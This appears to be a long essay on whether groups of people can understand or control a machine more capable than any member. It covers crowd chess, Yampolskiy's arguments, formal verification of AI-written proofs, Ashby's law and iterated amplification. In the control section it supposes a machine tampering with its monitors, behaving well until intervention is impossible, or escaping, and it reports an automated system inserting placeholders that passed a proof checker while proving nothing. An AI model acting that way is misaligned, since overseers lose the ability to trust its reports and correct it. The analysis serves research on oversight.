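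Even with good forecasts, a firm would still have to decide what to do. Yudkowsky knows of no method that combines many people's strategic judgement as well as markets combine their predictions, and says outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one a firm is following. His evidence is that a company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive. Investors may have known for years that the appointment was a mistake, but they could not make money by correcting it, so the executive stayed.

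This evidence is anecdotal, since neither Yudkowsky nor the commenter says how often such rises happen, and people remember the dramatic cases. But the claim requires only that people can sometimes see a firm's mistakes before the firm corrects them, and most employees could give an example.

The commenter concludes that corporations are not superintelligences because they are not efficient. Someone correctly replied that instrumental efficiency is relative, as the definition already implies, since an agent can be efficient compared with one rival and not with another. A firm may also be efficient in one field and not in another. A passenger who thinks of a better shape for the 777's wing should assume that she has overlooked something, but she might be right that Boeing should have launched a different aircraft. Firms' inefficiency therefore shows that they lack the general superiority that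 makes a superintelligence worrying, because people can still spot their mistakes on the questions that matter most, but it does not rule out that firms are sometimes superhuman.

### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky argues that people combine inefficiently. His main evidence is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, beat a team that anyone on the internet could join. He infers that one person can defeat a group with thousands of times as much brain matter if that person is a little more talented and practised than the group's members. He attributes this to the slowness of human speech, which limits how much people can share.

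Microsoft hosted the game, which lasted four months. Kasparov moved every other day. Four coaches, aged 14 to 19, each recommended a reply, and anyone could then vote until the next morning. The organisers played the move with the most votes. Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* that three million people visited the site and that voting quickly grew to about 5,000. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the voters saw only the coaches' suggestions. The rest used a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became the regular analysts.

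The World team's most original move came from one person. *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) describes how Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American who coached the World team, found a new tenth move while studying positions on an old pocket chess set. She checked it with two grandmasters and persuaded another coach to recommend it. The move won 53 per cent of the vote, and Kasparov later called it "an important contribution to chess".

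After that, the World worked more like a research team than an electorate. Krush kept a growing record of possible moves and replies, and others added ideas and corrections. Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who won an official world championship while the game was in progress, found an error in her analysis of the sixteenth move and persuaded her to consider a better move. Three moves later, people on the bulletin board found a flaw in a suggestion from Khalifman's chess school. Krush's recommendation won every vote from the tenth move to the fiftieth, once by less than half a percentage point.

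Computer analysis later showed that the World could still have drawn the game after 50 moves with perfect play. It lost the draw on move 54, when voters chose Krush's recommendation. The other three coaches had recommended two other moves between them, and either would have held the draw. The World therefore fell short of its nominal group at the decisive moment, because voters passed over the correct moves its coaches had found. Even then the win was hard to find, and Marko and Haworth note that Kasparov's own analysis just after the game missed it.

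Four moves later, an email problem delayed Krush's recommendation to Microsoft, and a weaker move won the vote. The World's position was already lost, though the delay made its defeat look like an accident. Players also worried about people voting more than once, and one showed it was possible by casting 5 per cent of the votes for a single move himself. Microsoft said that such cheating affected only the 59th move, where it cancelled the result.

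Kasparov's game against the World supports Yudkowsky's claim that adding people to a group does not make it proportionally stronger. But most voters only chose among the coaches' suggestions, so Kasparov was really playing a few dozen analysts with chess programs, not thousands of people thinking hard about chess. He also had help, since he read the World's discussions during the game and sometimes consulted two other grandmasters.

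The game cannot settle whether the World showed strong synergy either. That would require comparing the World with its own best member, and Kasparov was not a member. Khalifman or another of the World's strongest players would have had to face Kasparov alone under the same conditions, and none did. Grandmasters and amateurs corrected each other's analysis, which suggests that the World played better than most of its members could have, and perhaps better than all of them. Losing one game to the strongest player in the world is not evidence against this.

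Other games of this kind ended differently. In 1996 Anatoly Karpov, another world champion, easily beat an internet team that had voted without comparable help. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, could only draw against more than 143,000 people. *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (The Week in Chess, 2025) reports that he gained a small advantage but could not use it, and that the World had advisers. *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* (TarjeiJS) reports that Carlsen thought the World had played soundly but not very adventurously. The organisers had predicted a different result, according to *Epic 46-day chess match that pitted Magnus Carlsen against 143,000 people* (The Independent).

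The draw shows that a well-advised crowd can match the best individual in a single game, but its members' thinking may not explain the result. By 2025, anyone with a phone could consult a chess program much stronger than Carlsen, so voters who broke the rules by using one could have improved the World's moves.

### Institutions as evidence about control

Yudkowsky calls the reassuring version of the comparison with firms the "precedented, therefore harmless" fallacy. He compares it to saying that an exploding star is nothing to worry about because it releases energy by nuclear fusion, as hydrogen bombs do, and society has managed to regulate hydrogen bombs. He also objects to the warning that corporations are the "real danger", which he argues changes the subject unless one has first shown that superintelligent machines are harmless or very unlikely. That requirement is too strong, since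 both could be dangerous, and the motives of the firms building AI matter whether or not those firms resemble it.

AI Impacts uses the comparison more carefully, as a reason to study particular institutions. In its research agenda, it asks which advantages of groups are found in real organisations, and which tasks even a large organisation cannot do much better than one person. It also asks whether any organisation has the features that some researchers expect to cause a catastrophe in AI, and if so, why no catastrophe has followed. The article's survey of experiments includes a little evidence on the limits of groups. In a 1938 study, for instance, groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them.

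The commenter who called efficiency relative also hoped to find institutions that people had constrained before the institutions became more capable. An example would be a multinational whose founders wrote its rules when it was a small company. Such cases could show whether rules survive when an institution learns how to get around them, but not what would happen with an agent that nobody can outthink on anything, because every institution so far has faced other people who could outthink it on something.

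### What carries over to many copies of a machine

A superintelligent machine might be a large group of copies. The table below shows which properties of organisations such a group would probably share.

| Property of organisations | Would many copies of an AI share it? |
|---|---|
| They divide work among specialists | Yes, on tasks that split into parts |
| Coordination takes effort and loses information | Yes, though perhaps less than among people |
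| Members can refuse to cooperate | Not as separate individuals |
| They think and react at human speed | No |
| They cannot redesign their members' minds | Probably not |
| They face rivals of similar strength | Only if other developers keep pace |

Groups of AI agents already gain from dividing work on some tasks, but they lose information when they pass it on. How much more communication a group needs as it grows depends on how it is organised. If every member has to talk to every other, ten members need 45 links and a thousand need 499,500. If each member reports to one superior, a thousand need only 999 links, but messages pass through more members. A commenter on *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* describes databases in which total communication grows only as fast as *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of machines. Going from a thousand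 machines to a million then only doubles the communication per machine. Another commenter replied that many problems do not divide so neatly, and that signals between distant data centres take time.

Arbital goes further, suggesting that an AI could run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. Copies might well share a goal and exchange information faster than people can speak. But copies that share a goal can still coordinate badly, as when the copies of Llama failed to pool their facts about four candidates.

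The people in an organisation limit what it can do, because they have interests and consciences. An executive may give up a profitable plan for fear of prison, and an employee may resign or tell a newspaper. Yudkowsky grants that tobacco companies have behaved like psychopaths, but notes that their staff would object to being turned into paperclips. This protection is limited, since twentieth-century states killed millions of people with the help of soldiers and officials who did not refuse. Copies of one model might provide even less protection. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful orders, but if the training fails in some situation, it will probably fail in every copy.

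Rivals also restrain firms. Yudkowsky imagines a company that has a competitor's chief executive murdered. It would face police, courts, an angry public and other firms, all made up of people who think as fast as its own managers. The employees who took the risk would also receive little of the benefit.

A machine would face similar opposition if several developers had systems of about the same ability. Yudkowsky fears that one developer could pull ahead before the others caught up. If a machine thought a thousand times faster than people, a two-month lead would give it about 167 years' worth of thinking. But if a fifth of its work was waiting for experiments, as in the earlier calculation, it would make only about ten months' worth of progress in that time.

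## Judging whether many people together can understand a machine that none of them understands

A machine much more intelligent than people might act on plans that no individual could follow. Some people hope that many of us could follow them together, as teams of engineers understand an airliner. That depends on what counts as understanding, and on whether the machine divides into parts that people can study separately.

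### Four achievements

Someone who claims to understand a machine may mean that she can predict its output, check it, explain it, or grasp the whole system.

People with enough labour can predict a machine's output without understanding it. Suppose a language model has to do 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word. One person doing one calculation per second would need more than 6,000 years to work out the word. A million people could do it in a little over two days, provided nobody had to wait for anyone else's result, and they might still have no idea why the model produced that word.

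Juliano (2019) points out in *Towards Transparent Machine Learning* that people can also understand a program without being able to predict what it will do. Someone who writes a chess program knows how it searches for moves, but if she could predict its moves, she could play as well as it does.

Checking an output means finding out whether it is right, however the machine arrived at it. Explaining an output means giving the reasons for it well enough to know what would have changed it. Understanding the whole system requires knowing how its parts depend on each other.

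| Achievement | What it allows people to do | Can a group divide the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting an output | Know what the machine will do before it does it | Yes, except for steps that have to wait for earlier ones |
| Checking an output | Tell whether it is right | Yes, if it breaks into steps that people can test separately |
| Explaining an output | Say why it came out this way and what would have changed it | Partly, because someone has to combine the pieces |
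| Grasping the whole system | Work out how a change in any part would affect the rest | Only if the parts interact little or people can summarise how they interact |

A group can have every piece of an explanation and still be unable to explain anything, just as the nurse and the pharmacist had distributed knowledge of a danger that neither recognised. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) describe mathematical understanding as a grasp of how ideas are related that is clear enough for people to question, and they accept that a community can have it. Their account suggests a reasonable standard, by which a group understands a machine if it can answer questions about how the parts fit together, even if different members answer different questions.

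### Yampolskiy's five arguments

Yampolskiy uses "incomprehensibility" to mean that no human can completely understand a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. This definition concerns one reader at a time. The design of the Boeing 777 was also too much for any one engineer to understand, so a group might still be able to understand a machine that is incomprehensible in this sense. His five arguments for incomprehensibility differ in how well they apply to a group with written records and computers.

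His broadest argument is about the number of states a mind can have. A human mind has a finite number, and some possible minds have more, so a human mind cannot represent every state of such a mind separately. The argument also applies to groups, but with a much higher limit. If one person's memory stores *n* bits, it has 2ⁿ possible states, and two such memories together have 2²ⁿ. Books and computers add many more, but the total is still finite, and a machine could exceed it.

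However, understanding something rarely requires representing every one of its states separately. One megabyte of computer memory has 2^8,000,000 possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Engineers can understand it because every bit works the same way. Counting states shows that people cannot copy a large enough mind in their heads, but it does not identify any decision that they could not understand.

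Yampolskiy's argument about compression assumes that an explanation has to be simpler than the model it explains. There are 2ᴺ strings of *N* bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If a decision corresponds to a string that nobody can shorten, the only exact explanation is as long as the original. This is true for every reader, but a group can read an explanation that is much too long for one person, so the explanation needs less compression. The counting argument also covers all possible strings, most of which are random noise. A model can recognise faces only because faces have patterns, and Yampolskiy does not show that its decisions correspond to strings nobody can shorten.

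Yampolskiy illustrates the problem with a network that uses a hundred facts about someone applying for a mortgage. If it reports only the two most important facts, the explanation is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. But if the applicant missed the pass mark by ten points, and the other 98 facts could have added at most three, the short explanation still correctly explains the refusal, even though it leaves out part of the score. An applicant who missed by one point might need the full explanation. Yampolskiy also considers machines that make only decisions they can explain, and rejects them because their decisions would sometimes be worse. People might accept worse decisions in order to get explanations, so this drawback doesn't make explanation impossible.

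The most serious difficulty for groups is Yampolskiy's argument that some ideas require more intelligence than anyone has. Adults simplify when they tell a five-year-old where babies come from, and Yampolskiy expects the gap between a superintelligence and an adult to be larger than the gap between an adult and a child. Adding people would not help if one person had to understand the whole idea, just as a thousand five-year-olds could not understand quantum physics.

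Yampolskiy suggests a barrier at an IQ of about 250, because nobody has ever scored so high. That is weak evidence, because an IQ of 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, and we would expect only about one person in 10²³ to reach it, however easy or hard the ideas in the world are. People can also make an idea easier by breaking it into stages or finding a better notation. Dividing one large number by another is laborious in Roman numerals, but schoolchildren can do it with modern ones. Another barrier he proposes is that people can keep only about seven items in mind at once, but written notes make up for this. Some ideas may still be impossible to break into stages or simplify. Yampolskiy supports this possibility with analogies, not a proof, so it is plausible but not established that some decisions are beyond any group.

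Another argument compares people to simple computing machines. A machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot check whether the brackets match in texts of every length, because some texts have more open brackets than it can store. A machine that can keep an unlimited list can do this easily. Yampolskiy thinks people are similarly limited compared with a superintelligence, but he concedes that with infinite time they would belong to the same class. A person with enough paper can carry out any procedure that a computer can. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, adds that an intelligent machine must obey the laws of physics, and that current physics gives no reason to think such a machine could compute anything an ordinary computer could not, given enough time and memory. For a group with records and computers, this argument is therefore only about speed and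 storage, though these may still limit the group severely in practice.

Finally, Yampolskiy appeals to a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. If a consistent system of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic, and a computer could list the axioms, then some true statements have no proof in that system. Yampolskiy matches decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. Adding readers or computers does not get round the theorem. But the theorem also limits the machine, which cannot have relied on a proof that does not exist. If the machine reached its decision by calculation, a record of the calculation shows how it did so. There may still be no proof that the decision was the best one available. Yampolskiy also says that his matching need not preserve what the decisions are about, so the argument does not identify any real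 decision that is beyond explanation.

None of the five arguments shows that all of a machine's decisions are impossible to understand, and Yampolskiy does not claim this. He expects very simple systems, such as programs that play noughts and crosses, to be completely understandable.

### Charlesworth's theorem and its scope

Yampolskiy also relies on the comprehensibility theorem of Arthur Charlesworth, a computer scientist who wanted to make precise the question of whether humans could understand software with full human-level intelligence, if such software can exist. In 2014 Charlesworth described the theorem as implying that no agent, natural or artificial, can meet a rigorous, deductive version of the requirement to understand itself. This holds even for fallible agents.

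The theorem is about agents understanding themselves. It is relevant to human-level software because people trying to understand a machine equivalent to themselves would, in effect, be trying to understand themselves. But it does not show that one agent cannot understand a different one. If we treat all of humanity as a single agent, the theorem limits how well humanity can understand itself, but it does not limit how well humanity can understand a machine. The theorem also covers only deduction, not experiment, which is how biologists have learned most of what they know about cells.

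Yampolskiy infers that a system that does not comprehend itself could not explain itself. This claim is too strong if it covers individual decisions. A driver can correctly explain that she took a side road because the motorway was closed, even if she does not know how her brain works.

Other impossibility results also leave particular cases open. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, but a program that prints one word and ends clearly will. Alfonseca and colleagues used results of this kind in 2021 to argue that nobody can decide in general whether an intelligent machine is safely contained. Fox disputes part of their reasoning. He finds that Rice's theorem, a standard result about what no program can decide about other programs, does not in general apply to the traits people care about in machines. Even where such a result applies, it rules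 out only a method that works for every machine, so people may still be able to prove something about the machine they have built.

### Source code that nobody has read in full

Juliano argues that a group can understand a machine that none of its members understands. He proposes machines that learn by writing ordinary source code, which engineers could read, instead of the long lists of numbers that make up today's neural networks. This was a research proposal without a working system.

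He accepts that nobody could understand all open-source software, which runs to billions of lines. But the people who work on each part understand that part, and as software has grown, more people have joined to maintain it. He concludes that people could understand a readable model with hundreds of billions of lines in the same way, by adding people until they had covered it all. If one person could master 100,000 lines, a model with 300 billion lines would need three million people.

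This calculation covers the parts but not how they interact. Suppose a program has 1,000 modules and each has its own expert. Any two modules may affect each other, so there are 499,500 pairs to examine. If each pair takes an hour and the experts divide the work equally, each expert will need about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. But some faults appear only when three modules interact, and there are 166,167,000 sets of three. At an hour each, examining them would take every expert about 80 years.

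Each expert's workload still grows if one expert is added for every new module. With 2,000 modules and 2,000 experts, there are 1,999,000 pairs of modules, so each expert's share doubles to about 1,000 hours. That share would stay the same only if each module interacted with a fixed number of others. With ten connections per module, 1,000 modules have 5,000 interacting pairs and 2,000 have 10,000, which is five hours per expert in both cases.

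Programmers try to keep connections few for this reason. They publish a short description of what each module does, so that others can use the module without reading its code. Juliano's argument therefore works best for systems whose designers wanted people to understand them. He would make readability a condition of the search for a model, but he admits that the first programs it produced would probably be incomprehensible, with meaningless strings of characters for function names.

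Juliano's proposal also has a gap, because it allows a readable program to use large tables of data that people may not understand, as long as the code is clear. The program that runs a neural network already fits this description, since it can be short while nearly everything the network has learned is in its table of numbers. He warns against moving complexity from the code into the data, but the more a system does this, the less people learn from reading its code.

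Juliano thinks people would most likely understand a superintelligence's program but not its output. The output might be too abstract, or it might arrive faster than specialists could study it, even if the whole population coordinated perfectly.

### The trusted sequence

Juliano suggests using a trusted sequence of AI systems for machines that develop too quickly for human readers to follow. People would understand the first system, which would help them understand the second, and so on. He requires each system to be better than the one before it at understanding its successor.

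The sequence depends on every step being right. If each system is right about its successor 95 per cent of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent, ten steps will all be right only 60 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, the figure is 90 per cent. People at the start of the sequence also have to understand what the last system reports. If its findings are too complicated, it will have to simplify them. The sequence may still provide good checks, but people will be trusting the last system's conclusions without knowing the reasons for them.

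AI reviewers can repeatedly miss the same error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that Q. Tang wrote with the help of AI. GPT-6 Pro drafted it and Codex, another OpenAI system, reviewed it, but a checking tool called OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof. Three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

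None of these reviewers was checking a more capable successor, so they were not a trusted sequence. But the case is a warning against counting reviews as independent, because reviewers with the same blind spot, like voters who share misleading evidence, could all make the same mistake. OSVerify can run on frontier models, so its success suggests that how a check is organised matters, as well as which model does it.

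### Proofs too long for one reader

Mathematicians have decades of experience with results that no one person has checked in full. The standard example is the classification of finite simple groups. In algebra, a group is a set of operations, such as the rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The theorem lists them all as 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, which fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles.

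Division of labour worked, but not perfectly. Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated much of the effort, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one part existed only as an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not publish a replacement until 2004, and it was more than 1,200 pages long. Mathematicians have also spent decades writing a shorter second proof, partly because the people who understood the original were growing old. The articles alone would not preserve the group's understanding, which depends on its members.

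Computers can take over much of the checking. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after several years the referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales then led a project to write out the whole proof in formal languages, and in 2014 computers finished checking it.

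People can check a formal proof without reading it or trusting the program that wrote it. The program records every step, and a much simpler program checks each step against fixed rules. People can read and test the checker, but they also have to make sure that the formal statement of the theorem means what they think it means.

In an extreme example, Hadari and Koberda report that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof had about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for formal proofs. The next day, according to Hadari and Koberda, two organisations that support Lean and its main library certified that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. Reading the proof at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. If the report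 is right, mathematicians can justify accepting the theorem but may be far from explaining why it is true.

Formal checking also depends on what people have already understood. After an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, one team tried to use an automated system to translate the argument into Lean. Park reports that Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory and the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. Another team completed a translation by assuming the two deepest results the argument relied on.

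### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

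Errors came to light quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* adds that OpenAI revised another 14. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's own review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision.

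At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had formal proofs in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable. He was more worried about the results without a formal proof, some of which might contain serious errors.

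Mathematicians have made much less progress in understanding the manuscripts than in checking them. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. These individual reactions do not show how many of the manuscripts are unreadable. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other authors better.

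*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) tries to make the release easier to read. Xie used AI to go through 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems are prominent, and extract lemmas and methods that others might reuse. Some of the manuscripts are 170 to 200 pages long. Xie did not verify the proofs or run any of the Lean code, so the survey only describes what the manuscripts claim. Xie also reports using one of the extracted lemmas to prove a further result about the size of electronic circuits. If that proof holds up, it is better evidence of understanding than a summary would be, because adapting an idea to a new problem takes more than knowing that it worked in the old one.

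The manuscripts also differ from the classification of finite simple groups in that somebody had to understand each part of the classification to write it. Hadari and Koberda point out that readers can no longer presume this of a paper, because a machine may have produced it and its author may only have checked it. The same difference applies to Juliano's comparison with open-source software. Unlike a group that builds something, a group that receives it from a machine doesn't start with people who understand the parts, and has to develop that understanding afterwards.

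How many people this takes depends on how fast the machine works. Suppose a specialist needs a month to understand one family of results properly. The 372 families would take one person 31 years, or 372 specialists a month, and the world has enough mathematicians for that. But a system that produced a family every three hours would produce 240 in 30 days and keep 240 specialists permanently busy. If we count three hours for each of the 4,000 problems, including the unsuccessful attempts, each family took about 32 hours. At that rate, one system would occupy about 22 specialists, and a hundred systems about 2,200.

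### When the proof and the explanation differ

Lean can confirm a theorem without confirming the written argument that people read to understand it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and this expression equals −1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the chatbot produced a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so the Lean proof did not confirm the original argument.

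Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. In one place, the written proof gives an estimate that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code proves a weaker one that needs five. In another, the code proves a different bound by a different method. They claim only that the Lean code does not guarantee that the written proof is right, not that the proof is wrong.

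Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians have a checked proof that is hard to read and a more readable one that nobody has fully checked. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. OpenAI published it on 8 September, and people were still trying to follow it after leading mathematicians met at the end of October.

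A machine's proofs may also be unfamiliar in style. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared which earlier results AI and human proofs cited for propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Proofs from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to the human proofs, and AI proofs were more likely to differ from human ones when a proposition's proof was more complex. Elementary geometry may be a poor guide to research mathematics, but if the pattern also holds in research, experts' experience will help them least with the hardest results.

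### From a machine's proofs to the machine itself

People can understand a proof without understanding the model that found it, and more mathematicians cannot make up for how little OpenAI has given outsiders to study. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI did not release its prompts, and that Sutherland would treat its claims about how the model solved the problems as unverified until others could repeat the work.

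Interpretability researchers, who study what the numbers inside a trained model do, have had only partial success. Park wrote in July 2026 that their methods were immature compared with the systems they were trying to explain. They could find fragments, such as groups of connected units that do a particular job, but they had no systematic theory of how large networks form concepts or why some abilities appear abruptly. In one well-known success, researchers trained a small network on modular arithmetic, which is how we add hours on a clock. They worked out that it had learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle, because they recognised the mathematics it used. Frontier models are many orders of magnitude larger, and training does not divide them into modules with published descriptions. Before a thousand researchers could divide the work of understanding one, they would have to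 find the boundaries between its parts.

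## Judging whether many people together can control a machine more capable than each of them

Controlling a machine means keeping its effects within limits people have chosen. A householder who can't explain how a gas boiler works can still use a thermostat to keep her rooms between 18 and 21 degrees, and she can close the gas valve if something goes wrong. She needs to know the temperature, notice a fault in time and have a working valve, but she doesn't need to predict or explain what the boiler does.

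People might therefore control a machine that they don't understand even as a group. But a boiler does nothing to defeat its thermostat, whereas a more capable machine with aims of its own might tamper with the measurements people use to monitor it, or behave well until nobody could intervene.

Having enough people to oversee a machine also doesn't guarantee that they will oversee it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) treats oversight as both understanding and controlling a process, and separates the capacity for oversight, such as expertise, labour and monitoring tools, from the oversight people carry out. A company could employ a thousand qualified reviewers and still release a system before they had examined it, because waiting costs money.

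### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In the 1950s the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby worked out how many different responses a controller needs. Suppose a machine can disturb a process in 12 ways, an operator has three buttons, and pressing the same button against two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes. Each button can then produce a given outcome for only one disturbance, so at most three disturbances can end in the same outcome. The 12 disturbances will therefore lead to at least four outcomes, however well she chooses. To get the same outcome every time, she would need 12 buttons.

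Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general rule as

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*,

where *V*(*D*) is the variety of the disturbances, *V*(*R*) that of the responses and *V*(*E*) that of the outcomes. *K* is whatever the process absorbs without any response, as thick walls even out the temperature of a house. If we measure variety in bits, the example gives 3.58 − 1.58, or 2 bits, which is four outcomes. Three buttons may still be enough if all four outcomes fall within the limits people have chosen.

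Adding operators with the same three buttons adds no variety, but adding one with a separate four-position lever does, because three buttons and four positions make 12 combinations. The two operators could then hold the process to one outcome if every disturbance has a combination that counters it and they agree on which to use.

They also have to know which disturbance they are facing. If their only information is an alarm that is either on or off, they can base only two responses on it, and the disturbances will still lead to at least six outcomes. A hundred people watching the same alarm know no more about the disturbance than one person would. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, connected his law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

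Ashby also noticed a weakness in controllers that respond only to errors. A thermostat acts only after the temperature has drifted from its setting, so it cannot keep a room at exactly the right temperature. The drift is harmless in a house, but this kind of control is dangerous where the first large error would be irreversible.

The law is less restrictive when one response works against every disturbance. It assumes that the same response to different disturbances gives different outcomes, and an off switch that stops all 12 disturbances breaks that assumption. Principia Cybernetica gives the example of a bacterium, which finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment just by moving about more or less at random. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls many applications of the law to human institutions "more art than science". Nobody can list all the ways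 an advanced AI might cause harm, so we cannot use the law to work out how many overseers would be enough.

### Yampolskiy's argument that full control is impossible

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts nothing less than certainty. He illustrates four types of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

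- Explicit control: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Implicit control: it stops at the first safe place.
- Aligned control: it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Delegated control: without waiting for an order, it takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do him good.

People can give dangerous orders under explicit control, while the machine is in charge under delegated control. Yampolskiy argues that the types in between trade safety against control and guarantee neither.

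He also offers a proof that explicit control is never complete. If someone orders a machine to "Disobey!", it disobeys by obeying and obeys by disobeying. Neither a machine nor a person can satisfy this order, and the paradox has little to do with keeping a machine's effects within limits, since a car that hears the order and stays parked has done nothing dangerous.

Another argument relies on Conant and Ashby's theorem that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of what it regulates. Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot regulate a superintelligence, because they cannot model one. But the theorem concerns the best possible regulator, and the householder manages with a much worse one.

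Yampolskiy also cites the result that no method can test every possible program for safety. The AI researcher Stuart Russell replies that people don't have to control whatever machine they are given, because they can design one to be safe. Yampolskiy doubts that they will. He estimates that about 100 of the 10,000 people at a leading machine-learning conference attend its safety workshop. He calculates that even if each were ten times as productive as other researchers, they would have only a 9 per cent chance of building the first general AI.

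Workshop attendance is a poor guide to who builds the most capable systems. A better reason to doubt Russell's reply is that developers train today's models instead of designing them part by part, and he makes an exception for methods that guarantee we won't understand the result.

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter reply instead that people choose a machine's goals, and that greater intelligence is no threat if the machine uses it only to help them. Yampolskiy objects that an adviser with exactly our values would not be very useful, while one with better values would impose them on us. But he confuses values with knowledge, since a doctor can want the same thing as her patient and still know much more about how to achieve it. The hard part is making sure the machine has the intended goals. Everitt and Hutter agree that controlling a much more intelligent machine may be nearly impossible if it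 is trying to escape.

Yampolskiy argues that a machine that obeys people will also obey malicious people, and that anyone with a copy of a safe program might remove its restrictions and distribute the altered version. This argument becomes stronger when more people share control. A group of controllers therefore has to agree on limits and protect the controls from its own members.

Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully control very simple programs. He also accepts that they could trade some of a machine's capability for more control, and that such a machine might be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk. His argument is therefore strongest against claims that control is certain, and it doesn't rule out methods that reduce the risk.

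### Splitting a question that nobody can answer

One such method tries to make a limited person a better judge by giving her a team. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) called it iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person receives a question too hard for her and splits it into smaller questions. Copies of an AI model answer these, and she combines their answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. Copies of the improved model form a better team, and the process repeats. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of an enormous team of copies of that person.

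Their main example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. The person might split it into three questions, and her helpers might split each of those again:

| First level | Second level |
|---|---|
| Which design is more useful? | Whom does each serve badly? How many people can each carry? How often will each run late? |
| Which costs less overall? | What will each cost to build? What will each cost to maintain? How much disruption will each cause? |
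| What could go wrong? | Which parts are untested? What happens in an emergency? What if too few people use it? |

Suppose the second-level answers are that design A would cost 2 billion to build and 50 million a year to maintain, while design B would cost 1.5 billion and 90 million. The helper responsible for costs adds up 30 years, ignoring interest, and reports that A comes to 3.5 billion and B to 4.2 billion. Another helper reports that B would carry 10 per cent more passengers. If the remaining answers are about equal for both designs, the person at the top only has to decide whether the extra passengers are worth 0.7 billion. This is a value judgement, and she can make it without reading either design in full.

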